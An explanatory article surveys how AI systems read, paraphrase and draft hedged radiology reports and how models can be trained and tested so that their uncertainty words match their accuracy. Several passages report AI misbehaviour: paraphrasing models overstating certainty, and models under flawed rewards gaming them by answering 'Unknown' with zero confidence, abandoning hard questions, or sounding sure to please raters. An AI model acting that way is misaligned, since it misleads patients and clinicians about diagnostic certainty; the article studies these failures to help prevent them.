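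OpenAI has measured how well its models follow its Model Spec as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), GPT-5 Thinking graded six models' answers to 596 short test conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, in 87%. Guo and Wolfe report improvements in honesty and transparency but give no separate figure for expressing uncertainty.

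The 87% therefore doesn't measure calibration. The conversations cover 225 points in the Spec, with an average of between two and three conversations per point. A grader can check whether a single answer contains a suitable hedge, but measuring how often "I think" comes before a correct answer would require many answers that use the phrase, on questions with known answers.

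## What happens to hedges when AI reads, rewrites or drafts radiology reports?

Much of the AI in radiology works on certainty phrases that a radiologist has already chosen, whereas a chatbot generates its own. Software turns the radiologist's phrases into labels so that researchers can train other models on the reports, and language models reword the phrases for patients. Some models draft reports from the image and have to supply the hedges themselves.

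### From one "uncertain" label to a probability

The software behind CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset from 2019, labeled each disease mentioned in a report as positive, negative or uncertain. It applied "uncertain" when it found a phrase from a fixed list. "Possible pneumonia" and "cannot exclude pneumonia" therefore got the same label, and a model trained on the labels could not learn the difference.

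Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, replaced the single label with a probability. They worked with 1,473 chest X-ray reports that contained 2,066 hedged statements about a finding, and called the resulting dataset Lunguage++. The method has six steps:

1. A language model picks out the words that express doubt in each statement. The researchers kept the 42 phrases that occurred at least ten times. The most common was "or" (373 times), followed by "likely" (239) and "may" (215).
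2. Four language models compare every pair of phrases ten times, using real sentences with the name of the finding hidden. Each time, they choose the sentence that makes the finding sound more certain. That comes to 34,440 comparisons.
3. TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players, turns the wins and losses into a score for each phrase. The scores run from 7.07 for "less likely" to 43.44 for "most likely".
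4. Two radiologists read ten sentences containing each of those two phrases and give a probability for each sentence. The averages were 17.0% and 83.9%.
5. A sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) through those two points converts any score *s* into a probability: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(*s* − 24.89))). A score of 24.89 gives 50%, and a score of 35 gives 71%.
6. The models compare each of the 2,066 statements, as a whole sentence, with phrases that have similar scores until its place in the ranking settles. The curve then gives its probability.

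The last step adjusts a phrase's probability for its context, so "probably pneumonia given patient history" can get a different probability from "probably pneumonia". The probabilities for hedged statements about pneumonia ranged from 10% to 87% and averaged 42%.

The ranking of the phrases has fair support. Six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on 78% of them on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual doctors' agreement ranged from 66% to 86%.

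The probabilities are less certain, because only two radiologists gave numbers, and only for the two phrases at the ends; the other 40 come from the curve. The curve also treats a gap in score as a gap in probability, but TrueSkill measures how reliably one phrase is ranked above another. If every model ranked "probable" above "likely", their scores would move apart even if the two phrases differed by only two percentage points.

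Hospitals may also define hedges differently. Memorial Sloan Kettering's certainty scale defines "less likely" as about 25%, so the two radiologists' 17% would understate the probability meant in a report from that hospital. None of the figures come from patients' outcomes, so the 42% reflects only how probable pneumonia sounds in these sentences.

Lunguage++ also gives probabilities to findings that the radiologist never mentioned. If a radiologist reports that heart failure is 80% likely, the software adds the signs that usually accompany it, such as an enlarged heart, and gives each the same 80% probability. Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a radiologist might be 90% sure of one sign and 60% sure of another. When an added finding conflicts with something the radiologist wrote, the software keeps the radiologist's version.

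### Grading certainty about blood clots

A report can leave room for doubt without using a hedging word. "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level," for example, doesn't rule out a clot in the smaller arteries beyond that level. In *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to grade the certainty of the whole impression instead of looking for phrases.

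Three radiologists sorted 173 CT reports by certainty into definitely negative (106), "probable" (35) and definitely positive (32). A model trained on 138 of these reports graded the remaining 35 with 94% accuracy, or about 33 right. That is a good result for so little training data, but the test set contained only six "probable" reports, and a program that always answered "definitely negative" would have got 23 of the 35 right.

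A test on 420 reports from another medical center was harder. The model was 90% accurate, but calling every report definite would have been 85% accurate. The model found only half of the 64 "probable" reports.

This second test combined definite positives and definite negatives, so it couldn't show whether the model ever confused the two. Liu and colleagues did find a case where the model graded a clearly positive statement as definitely negative, and they advise against relying on the model to rule out a clot. The "probable" grade also combines "may represent an embolus" with "no embolism, but the scan was limited", which suggest very different next steps.

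### One sentence, rewritten for a patient

Some radiology departments now offer AI-written summaries in everyday language, according to *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, a handout for patients. A faithful summary keeps each hedge at its original strength and attached to the right claim. The example sentences below are invented.

| Version | Text | What happened to the hedge |
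|---|---|---|
| Report | "Right lower lobe opacity, may represent pneumonia or atelectasis." | |
| Faithful | "There is a hazy patch in the lower part of your right lung. It may be pneumonia, or part of the lung may have collapsed." | Kept |
| Unfaithful | "You have pneumonia in the lower part of your right lung." | Dropped, along with the alternative |
| Unfaithful | "There may be a hazy patch in your right lung, caused by pneumonia." | Moved from the diagnosis to the patch |

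The last version would pass a simple count of hedging words because it still contains "may". But the radiologist was sure the patch was there and was uncertain only about its cause.

A summary can also mislead a patient even if a doctor would consider it faithful to the report. A radiologist checking a summary might not object if "probably" replaced "likely", but the patients in Ridley's survey read "probably" as much more certain than "likely".

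### How often does a rewrite change the certainty?

Patients find the rewritten reports easier to understand. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Patients rated the original reports 2.16 out of 5 for understandability and the rewritten ones 4.04. The pooled error rate was 7.2%. The rate for clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but that figure comes from only two studies. These rates cover errors in general, so they don't show how often a hedge changed.

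*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how certainty changes when models paraphrase radiology reports. Models paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half chosen because they contained a certainty phrase. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed, even slightly.

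| Model | Changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.1% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All but one of these models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and the larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, but it was also the judge and might favor its own wording. An older, separately trained classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order, which makes this bias a less likely explanation.

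In one real example, a radiologist mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible reason for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased this to give the disease as the cause.

The changes also built up when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. This could matter in a hospital where one program summarizes a report for the medical record and another rewrites that summary for the patient.

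When models rewrote a whole findings section, only 2–5% of sentences changed in certainty. This lower rate is partly expected because many sentences in a full report contain no hedge. It can still affect many patients: if each sentence independently had a 3% chance of changing, about a quarter of ten-sentence reports would contain at least one change.

Telling the model to be careful helps somewhat. Belem and colleagues tested this on scientific findings, not radiology reports. When they added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty, the share of paraphrases that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but changes that balance out on average could still alter an individual patient's report.

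### Changing the hedge on purpose

A different test is to change a phrase in the report and see whether the AI's summary changes too. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) did this with CT and MRI reports in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*. In one report, they replaced "no evidence of cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder) with "cannot exclude cholecystitis". The new summary kept the hedge, saying that inflammation "cannot be ruled out".

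Summaries by GPT-5 mini failed to reflect 22.3% of the altered certainty phrases, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 19.6%. Both models did better with the names of diseases, missing 8.1% and 11.7% respectively. The word "suspicious", which the researchers classed as a descriptive term, disappeared more than half the time with each model.

These rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-5 listed the differences between the old and new summaries, and software then searched the list for the altered term. If the list described the right change in other words, the software could count it as a miss.

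Models also added doubt and advice. In a smaller set of 105 summaries by GPT-5 mini, the researchers classified 100 additions that the reports didn't support, including 12 certainty phrases and 45 recommendations for follow-up. An invented recommendation can also act as a hedge, like the suggested extra scan in Reiner's example of the liver lesion.

### Can people tell when the certainty has changed?

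Two radiologists judged whether each of those 105 summaries had kept the report's level of certainty. Their agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who said "kept" equally often and otherwise answered at random would also score about 0.50. GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as well, at 0.52 and 0.54. GPT-5 estimated that GPT-5 mini preserved certainty in about 85% of summaries of the altered reports, but this estimate is hard to interpret because there was no reliable human judgment to check it against.

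Belem and colleagues had a similar problem, because the 129 people who compared pairs of texts for them agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). Their judge model matched the average opinion better than a typical individual did, so its totals are more believable than its judgment of any one sentence.

A clearer set of grading rules might help. AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes a rubric that Armstrong and colleagues at Stanford published in September 2026. The rubric grades a summary from 1 to 3 on clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity. A 1 on anything except verbosity makes a summary unsafe to send, so a badly distorted hedge is enough to block it.

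On the research team, three lay members and three radiologists graded 60 reports with the rubric, and the two groups' overall grades agreed closely (an alpha of 0.87). Agreement was lower among people outside the team, at 0.51 for 19 lay participants and 0.65 for 12 radiologists. In a larger trial, 80 lay participants agreed only moderately with the reference grades (a kappa of 0.43), and so did ChatGPT-5 (0.44). These figures combine the rubric's attributes, and certainty may be harder to grade than tone or length.

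### Do drafted hedges track the model's errors?

A model that drafts reports learns from radiologists' wording, including their different habits. It could learn to use the phrase "likely pneumonia" but be wrong more often than radiologists are if it is less accurate at picking out the right images. For example, if 80% of patients have pneumonia when radiologists use the phrase, the figure for the model's reports might be 60%, even though the wording would look normal.

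There is very little direct evidence on what happens to hedges when AI reads, rewrites or drafts radiology reports. Alabed and colleagues noted that none of the more than 1,000 AI radiology tools approved in the United States was a generative language model for clinical reporting. Most of what is known about hedges in AI-drafted reports comes from research models.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, built a model that looks again at part of a chest X-ray when its reasoning becomes uncertain. They also compared how often the model and radiologists used certain hedges. Radiologists used "appears" 2.03 times per thousand words. The model used it 4.34 times after training on written examples, and 8.11 times after further training that rewarded better reports. For "suggestive of", the rates were 0.49 for radiologists and 2.17 and then 4.74 for the model.

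The model therefore exaggerated a few generic phrases rather than accurately copying the radiologists' style. One likely reason is that another language model had rewritten sentences in its training examples to include a hedge from a fixed list.

The second looks give some idea of whether the model was uncertain about the right cases. By the researchers' standard, 35% of the test cases needed one. After the first stages of training, the model took a second look at 25.5% of all cases and 25.6% of those that needed one, which is about what random choice would achieve. After the final stage, it took a second look at 51.6% of all cases and 64.3% of those that needed one, which is only a little better than chance.

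Chen and colleagues based their idea of uncertainty on the hedges in radiologists' reports. A model could match that standard by learning where radiologists hedge, without learning where it makes its own mistakes. They also mention better calibration for individual findings, but they tested the model only with automatic measures, and no radiologists assessed its reports.

Human readers' hedges are an imperfect guide too: in *CheXthought*, hedging and disagreement with the original report went together only loosely.

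### Why a good score can hide a changed hedge

Researchers usually grade a drafted report by comparing it with the radiologist's. One family of scores, including BLEU and ROUGE, counts shared words and sequences of words. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Right lower lobe opacity, likely pneumonia", and two models produced these drafts:

- "Right lower lobe opacity, unlikely pneumonia" shares five of its six words with the original, or 83%.
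- "Hazy area at the right lung base, probably pneumonia" shares two of its nine words, or 22%.

The first draft reverses the radiologist's opinion and gets much the better score.

Other scores compare medical content. CheXbert, for example, labels 14 findings in each report and checks whether the labels match. This would catch a change from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", but it can miss a change from "possible" to "cannot exclude" if both count as uncertain, a limitation it shares with CheXpert's labels.

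A model can score well and still hedge very differently from radiologists. On its main test set, Chen and colleagues' model beat seven others on five of six language scores and all five clinical scores, but it used "appears" four times as often as radiologists do.

Graded probabilities like those in Lunguage++ could make such changes visible. If the radiologist's sentence were assigned a probability of 75% and the draft's 20%, a score could record the 55-point difference. The score would still measure only how closely the draft matched the radiologist, who may have been wrong about the patient.

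## How can an AI model be trained to use words that match its accuracy?

To make a model's words match its accuracy, developers have to compare its answers with the truth and adjust its wording to fit. Researchers have done this by replacing phrases after the model has written its answer, by grading the confidence the model states, and by grading what a reader concludes from its text. Training a model to imitate radiologists' reports isn't enough, because it doesn't teach the model where it makes mistakes.

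### Teaching GPT-3 its own error rate

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, started this line of work with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For each kind of addition and subtraction problem, they gave GPT-3 100 questions and counted the right answers. If it got 19 right, they labeled all its answers to that kind of problem "19%". They then trained it on about 10,000 of these labeled examples to state its confidence with each new answer.

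The labels were based on how often GPT-3 itself answered correctly, because its strengths differed from people's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at simple multiplication. The same reasoning applies to X-rays. Developers could use radiologists' reports to teach a model the format and vocabulary, but they would need patients' outcomes to teach it when to write "likely".

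In another version, GPT-3 chose from five words, each standing for a 20-point range of probability. It was very slightly better calibrated with the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" than with words ranging from "lowest" to "highest". A model can evidently learn whatever meaning the training labels give a word. Developers can therefore tie "consistent with" to 95% or to 65%, and the right choice depends on who will read it.

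### Swapping phrases afterwards

Wang and colleagues leave the model, or the radiologist, unchanged and work out which phrases to replace. They start by giving every possible swap a cost:

cost of replacing phrase *k* with phrase *l* = (error after the swap − error now) / *a*

The error is the expected calibration error, and *a* is the share of reports that use phrase *k*. Dividing by *a* adjusts the result for the share of reports changed, so that swaps of common and rare phrases are comparable.

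In the invented example of 100 reports, 60 said "likely". Readers took the word to mean a 75% chance of disease, but 60% of those patients had it, a gap of 15 points. The error across all 100 reports was 13 points. Replacing "likely" with "possible", which readers take as 50%, would shrink the gap to 10 points and the total error to 10. Dividing the change in total error by the share of reports that said "likely" gives (10 − 13) / 0.6, or −5 points, and a negative result means an improvement. Replacing "likely" with a phrase read as 95% would raise the total error to 25 points, for a result of +20.

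A program then chooses what share of each phrase's uses to replace with each other phrase, to minimize the sum of each share times its cost. This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to move goods from warehouses to shops. Wang and colleagues add one term to the sum that controls how far the program can split a phrase among several replacements, and another that penalizes changes in how often each phrase appears overall.

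The program might change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". Because it receives only the word and not the image, it would have to pick the 30% at random, and two similar patients could get different reports. Wang and colleagues chose a setting that rarely splits a word's uses in this way.

Swapping can also make reports better calibrated but less useful. If every "likely" and "unlikely" in the invented reports became "possible", readers would expect 50% of the patients to have the disease, and 44% would have it. The error would fall from 13 points to 6, but every report would use the same phrase. Wang and colleagues warn against a similar result, in which radiologists replace every "present" with "maybe". The penalty on changes in overall use helps prevent this but leaves a larger calibration error.

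For edema (fluid in the lungs), where the radiologists were overconfident, the advice was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, where they were too cautious, the advice in the paper's text is to replace "absent" with "may", but the advice in a figure caption is to replace "present" with "may". Only the text's version makes sense, because overly cautious radiologists need stronger phrases, and "may" is weaker than "present".

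Even that version is awkward advice, because a radiologist who writes "absent" has seen no lung collapse (atelectasis) on the X-ray. CT can show collapse that an X-ray misses, so writing "may represent atelectasis" would bring the report closer to the CT results on average, but it would describe something the radiologist didn't see. The swaps improved calibration on reports that the researchers had set aside for testing, but nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it.

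Wang and colleagues also applied the method to language models from 2024. The models answered science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and chose one of twelve phrases for each answer. The researchers used half the questions to find the swaps and the other half to test them. The table shows the expected calibration error, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

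| Model | SciQ, before | SciQ, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The swaps helped a lot where a model was badly calibrated but did not help where it was already well calibrated. They did not change the answers, so GPT-4o still answered only 35% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly.

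The new phrases weren't very informative either. After the swaps, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome on TruthfulQA was 0.21 for all three models. A model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have scored 0.22 or 0.23.

These errors depend on the probabilities assigned to the twelve phrases, and GPT-4o supplied both the phrases and the probabilities. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's error on SciQ was 0.11 with its own list and 0.20 with phrases and meanings from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model does better when it relies on its own understanding of the phrases. But users will interpret "probably" in their own way, so the error they experience may be closer to 0.20.

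Swapping single words also ignores the rest of the sentence, as Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, point out. "I believe it is probably pneumonia, though I could be wrong" contains three cues, and changing "probably" adjusts only one. Their method rewrites the whole statement:

1. The model answers a question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence.
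2. A curve fitted to earlier questions with known answers corrects that confidence. It might turn 90% into 65%.
3. The software looks up hedges that readers take to mean about 65%, in a dictionary prepared in advance.
4. Another language model rewrites the answer using those hedges.

With this measure of confidence, the method cut calibration error by an average of 45–59% across five models, depending on the question set. Three small language models served as the "readers" that determined what each hedge meant, though the researchers checked them against human ratings.

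### Grading the confidence a model states

Developers can instead change the model itself by grading the confidence it states during training. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability against what happened. It is "proper" if stating one's honest belief earns the best grade on average. Squared error is a proper rule. If the stated probability is *q*, the loss is (*q* − 1)² when the claim is true and *q*² when it is false.

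Take a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia and a writer who must choose from three phrases on Memorial Sloan Kettering's certainty scale.

| Phrase | Stated probability | Loss if pneumonia is present | Loss if it is absent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| "less likely" | 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.2125 |
| "possible" | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

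The expected loss for "less likely" is 0.3 × 0.5625 + 0.7 × 0.0625 = 0.2125. In general it is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true chance and *q* is the chance the phrase stands for. The choice of phrase affects only the second term, which is smallest when *q* is closest to *p*. "Unlikely" and "possible" tie because each is 20 points away from 30%.

Suppose a scoring rule takes away one point when a report calls a disease absent or unlikely and the patient turns out to have it, and has no other penalties. If the chance of disease is 30%, "unlikely" loses 0.3 points on average. "Cannot exclude" never loses points, so no phrase can score better, even if the chance of disease is only 1%. Critics of hedging think fear of lawsuits gives radiologists roughly this incentive. Training a model to avoid complaints about missed diagnoses would create the same incentive.

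*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting doubt. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Nine of the ten widely used tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

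Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At the 50% threshold, the guess above would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" would be better.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a scoring rule in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and software adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. Their model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence *q* as a number. The reward is

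reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64.

The first term is essential because, with squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that accurately states its chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model's average score is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

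*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, gave almost no right answers after being trained on squared error alone. Late in training, under similarly flawed rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Doubling the weight of the squared error caused subtler damage. An honest answer then earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model scores higher by giving up on those questions. In one reading test, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions, compared with 63% to 53% on the easiest. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems and collapsed completely on another. A hospital that graded radiologists mainly on calibration might similarly encourage them to call every difficult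 scan indeterminate.

Tan and colleagues also connect Kalai and colleagues' exam to scoring rules. A model that states 70% confidence would answer in any exam with a threshold below 70% and decline in the rest. Averaging its exam scores over many thresholds gives a reward for the stated 70%. They prove that, under such a reward, stating its true confidence earns the model at least as much reward on average as stating any other. If the frequency of thresholds is highest at 0% and falls at a constant rate to zero at 100%, the average is exactly Damani and colleagues' formula.

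Other choices of threshold give rules that punish overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, or the reverse. Honest answers still score highest under these rules, unlike under the one-sided rule that favors "cannot exclude". In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models generally leaned in the direction the rule punished less. A rule that punishes overconfidence more could therefore suit a hospital that worries more about false certainty than excessive caution.

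Several newer projects build on Damani and colleagues' reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of answers, which is closer to a radiologist's list of possible diagnoses than a single answer is. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), developers who know the right label for every example can train directly on the scoring rule and reach the same optimum without the random noise of reinforcement learning.

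The models from Damani and colleagues and from Tan and colleagues express uncertainty as numbers. Developers could instead train a model to choose a phrase from a certainty scale, then score the phrase using the midpoint of its range, much as Lin and colleagues did with their five words. Eikema and colleagues train models to use hedging words directly, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that this made the hedges better calibrated.

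The harder problem in radiology is knowing whether an answer was correct. A program can check a sum, but many patients with "possible pneumonia" recover without anyone confirming the diagnosis. If developers treat CT reports as the correct answers, the model learns to predict the CT radiologist's opinion. Random errors in the labels would also teach it to be underconfident about likely diagnoses.

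### Grading what a reader concludes

A scoring rule needs a probability for each phrase, and readers disagree about those probabilities. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids assigning probabilities to phrases by calling a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. In the paper's example, a doctor reads a model's clinical note and then judges what disease the patient has.

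"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model merged them into one summary. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a trivia question and 5% named another, the summary expressed high confidence in the first band and low confidence in the second. Training on these summaries taught Llama to express in words how much its own answers varied.

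The second stage used reinforcement learning:

1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The model writes the paragraph without seeing the question itself.
3. A simulated reader sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability for each answer the paragraph suggests.
4. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

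The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the right answer, so it is −0.22 at 80% and −2.30 at 10%. The logarithm is also a proper scoring rule, but Damani and colleagues couldn't simply add it to their reward for correctness, because the sum could reward a model for deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A model can't benefit from doing that here because the question is fixed in advance. If its paragraph argues for a false answer, the reader assigns a lower probability to the true one, which lowers the reward.

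Readers, both human and simulated, were much better calibrated when they read the trained model's text than when they read text from a version trained only to be factual. The trained model's accuracy was similar or better. Band and colleagues also found that its statements covered a wide range of confidence and that the stronger ones were right more often, so the model hadn't just learned to express the same average confidence everywhere.

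In radiology, the words a model learns would depend on who its readers are. If they were radiologists, the model could write "consistent with" for a 95% chance of cancer. It would need a firmer phrase for primary care doctors, many of whom think "consistent with" means a much lower probability. Patients in Ridley's survey took "probably" to mean near certainty, so a model trained on how they understand the word might use it only for diagnoses that are almost certain.

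Training on a mix of readers would favor phrases that they interpret the same way. Suppose the true chance of disease is 90%. Half of the readers take "consistent with" to mean 95% and half take it to mean 60%, while all of them take "very likely" to mean 85%. With squared error, the average loss beyond the unavoidable part is 0.046 for "consistent with" and 0.0025 for "very likely". If all readers took "consistent with" to mean 95%, the two phrases would tie. The loss grows with both the spread of the readings and the error of their average, so the model would learn to avoid phrases such as "compatible with" that readers interpret differently.

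This benefit disappears if the simulated reader always gives a typical answer, as the larger models did when Belem and colleagues asked them about certainty phrases. Its answers would need to vary as real people's do. Band and colleagues also told their readers to ignore what they already knew, whereas a referrer combines the report with the patient's history. A model trained with such readers could mislead a referrer, who may adjust for a disease's rarity when the report has already done so.

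Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can then get a higher reward for sounding sure than for being right. Band and colleagues' method instead bases the reward on readers' forecasts, so a wrong forecast lowers it even if the reader liked the model's confident paragraph.

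### Calibrated and informative?

Training on a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, partly answers the objection that a calibrated writer can be useless. The invented radiologist who wrote "44% chance of disease" on every report had a lower calibration error than the one who used "likely" and "unlikely", but a higher average squared error (0.246 versus 0.226). This is because squared error also rewards phrases that separate sick patients from well ones.

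A better reward can't supply knowledge the model lacks, though. If nothing inside the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is state its average accuracy every time. Damani and colleagues' model could partly distinguish them. On the kind of question it had trained on, its calibration was nearly perfect, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of only 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

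### New subjects and new hospitals

That near-perfect calibration didn't carry over to other subjects. Damani and colleagues trained their models on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA), then tested them on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. The table shows the expected calibration error.

| Model | HotpotQA | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
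| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward was still worthwhile, since ordinary training made calibration on the other sets worse than no training. But an average error of 21 points is large, more than the difference between "less likely" and "unlikely" on Sloan Kettering's scale. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar subjects the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

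A change in difficulty alone can make a model's stated confidence inaccurate. GPT-3's typical accuracy was 21% on the kinds of problem Lin and colleagues trained it on, and 65% on test problems with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. It remained too cautious on these easier problems, although it did better than a model that always stated the same confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the fixed-confidence model.

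Other methods transferred more successfully. Band and colleagues trained their model on trivia, and it remained better calibrated than its rivals on biomedical questions and when writing short biographies. Yeh and colleagues fitted their correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, and the error fell by 30–62% on average. They explain that a correction can transfer when a model's errors are in the same direction on both sets.

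The radiologists Wang and colleagues studied were too cautious about atelectasis and too confident about infection. Weakening every phrase would improve the reports on infection but make those on atelectasis worse, so each condition would need its own correction.

An indeterminate report can also correspond to different risks in different groups of patients. Appendicitis was present in 36% of patients with such reports in Bangkok, but in 80% of those in a study where every patient had surgery. A model that learned to write "possible" for indeterminate scans in the first group would badly understate the risk in the second, even if it read scans equally well in both. A hospital would have to check the model's wording against its own patients' outcomes before relying on it.

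## How can an AI model's uncertainty words be checked?

A check can start by counting how often a model's "likely" answers are right. A model could pass that test and still mislead people if readers take "likely" to mean something else or if the model attaches it to every answer. Radiology has had both problems and several others, so a thorough check needs five parts.

| What to check | What went wrong in radiology | What the check needs |
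|---|---|---|
| How often answers with each phrase are right | Few hospitals knew how often "likely" was right | Questions with known answers, and many uses of each phrase |
| Whether a phrase keeps its meaning | Clinicians gave the same phrase different probabilities on different days | The same counts for each subject, rewording and model version |
| What probability readers take from it | Primary care doctors read "consistent with" as weaker than radiologists did | Estimates from the people who will read the answers |
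| What readers do next | A vague report about a lung density led to no follow-up | An experiment that records what people accept and what they verify |
| Whether the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones | "May represent" COVID-19 stayed close to the base rate | The first set of counts, compared with a model that hedges everything equally |

### How often is each phrase right?

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, asked seven models questions from seven datasets and told them to include one certainty phrase in each answer. They calculated how often answers with each phrase were right, then used those rates to predict accuracy on new questions. The predictions were off by an average of 8 percentage points on questions from the same dataset and 18 points on questions from a different one. When the models gave a percentage instead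 of a phrase, the average error was 17 points. The phrases therefore predicted accuracy better than the models' own percentages, but only when the new questions came from the same dataset.

Liu and colleagues also fault the models for having almost no phrases for answers that were nearly always wrong. That seems harsh, because several of the datasets had yes-or-no questions, where even a guess is right half the time.

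### How many answers are enough?

Suppose "likely" should mean 75%, but a model's "likely" answers are right only 60% of the time. The standard error of the observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of uses. The table assumes that exactly 60% of the sampled answers are right.

| Uses of "likely" | Standard error | True rates that fit the result (95% interval) |
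|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 41–77% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50–69% |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 55–65% |

With 25 uses, 75% is still a plausible value, so the check is inconclusive. Results also vary from sample to sample, so a check with 25 uses would detect this 15-point shortfall less than half the time, while one with 100 uses would detect it almost nine times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shortfall would require about 600 uses.

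If a model writes "unlikely" in one answer out of 50, a tester needs about 5,000 answers to collect 100 uses of the word. Asking 20 questions five times each doesn't give 100 independent examples, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

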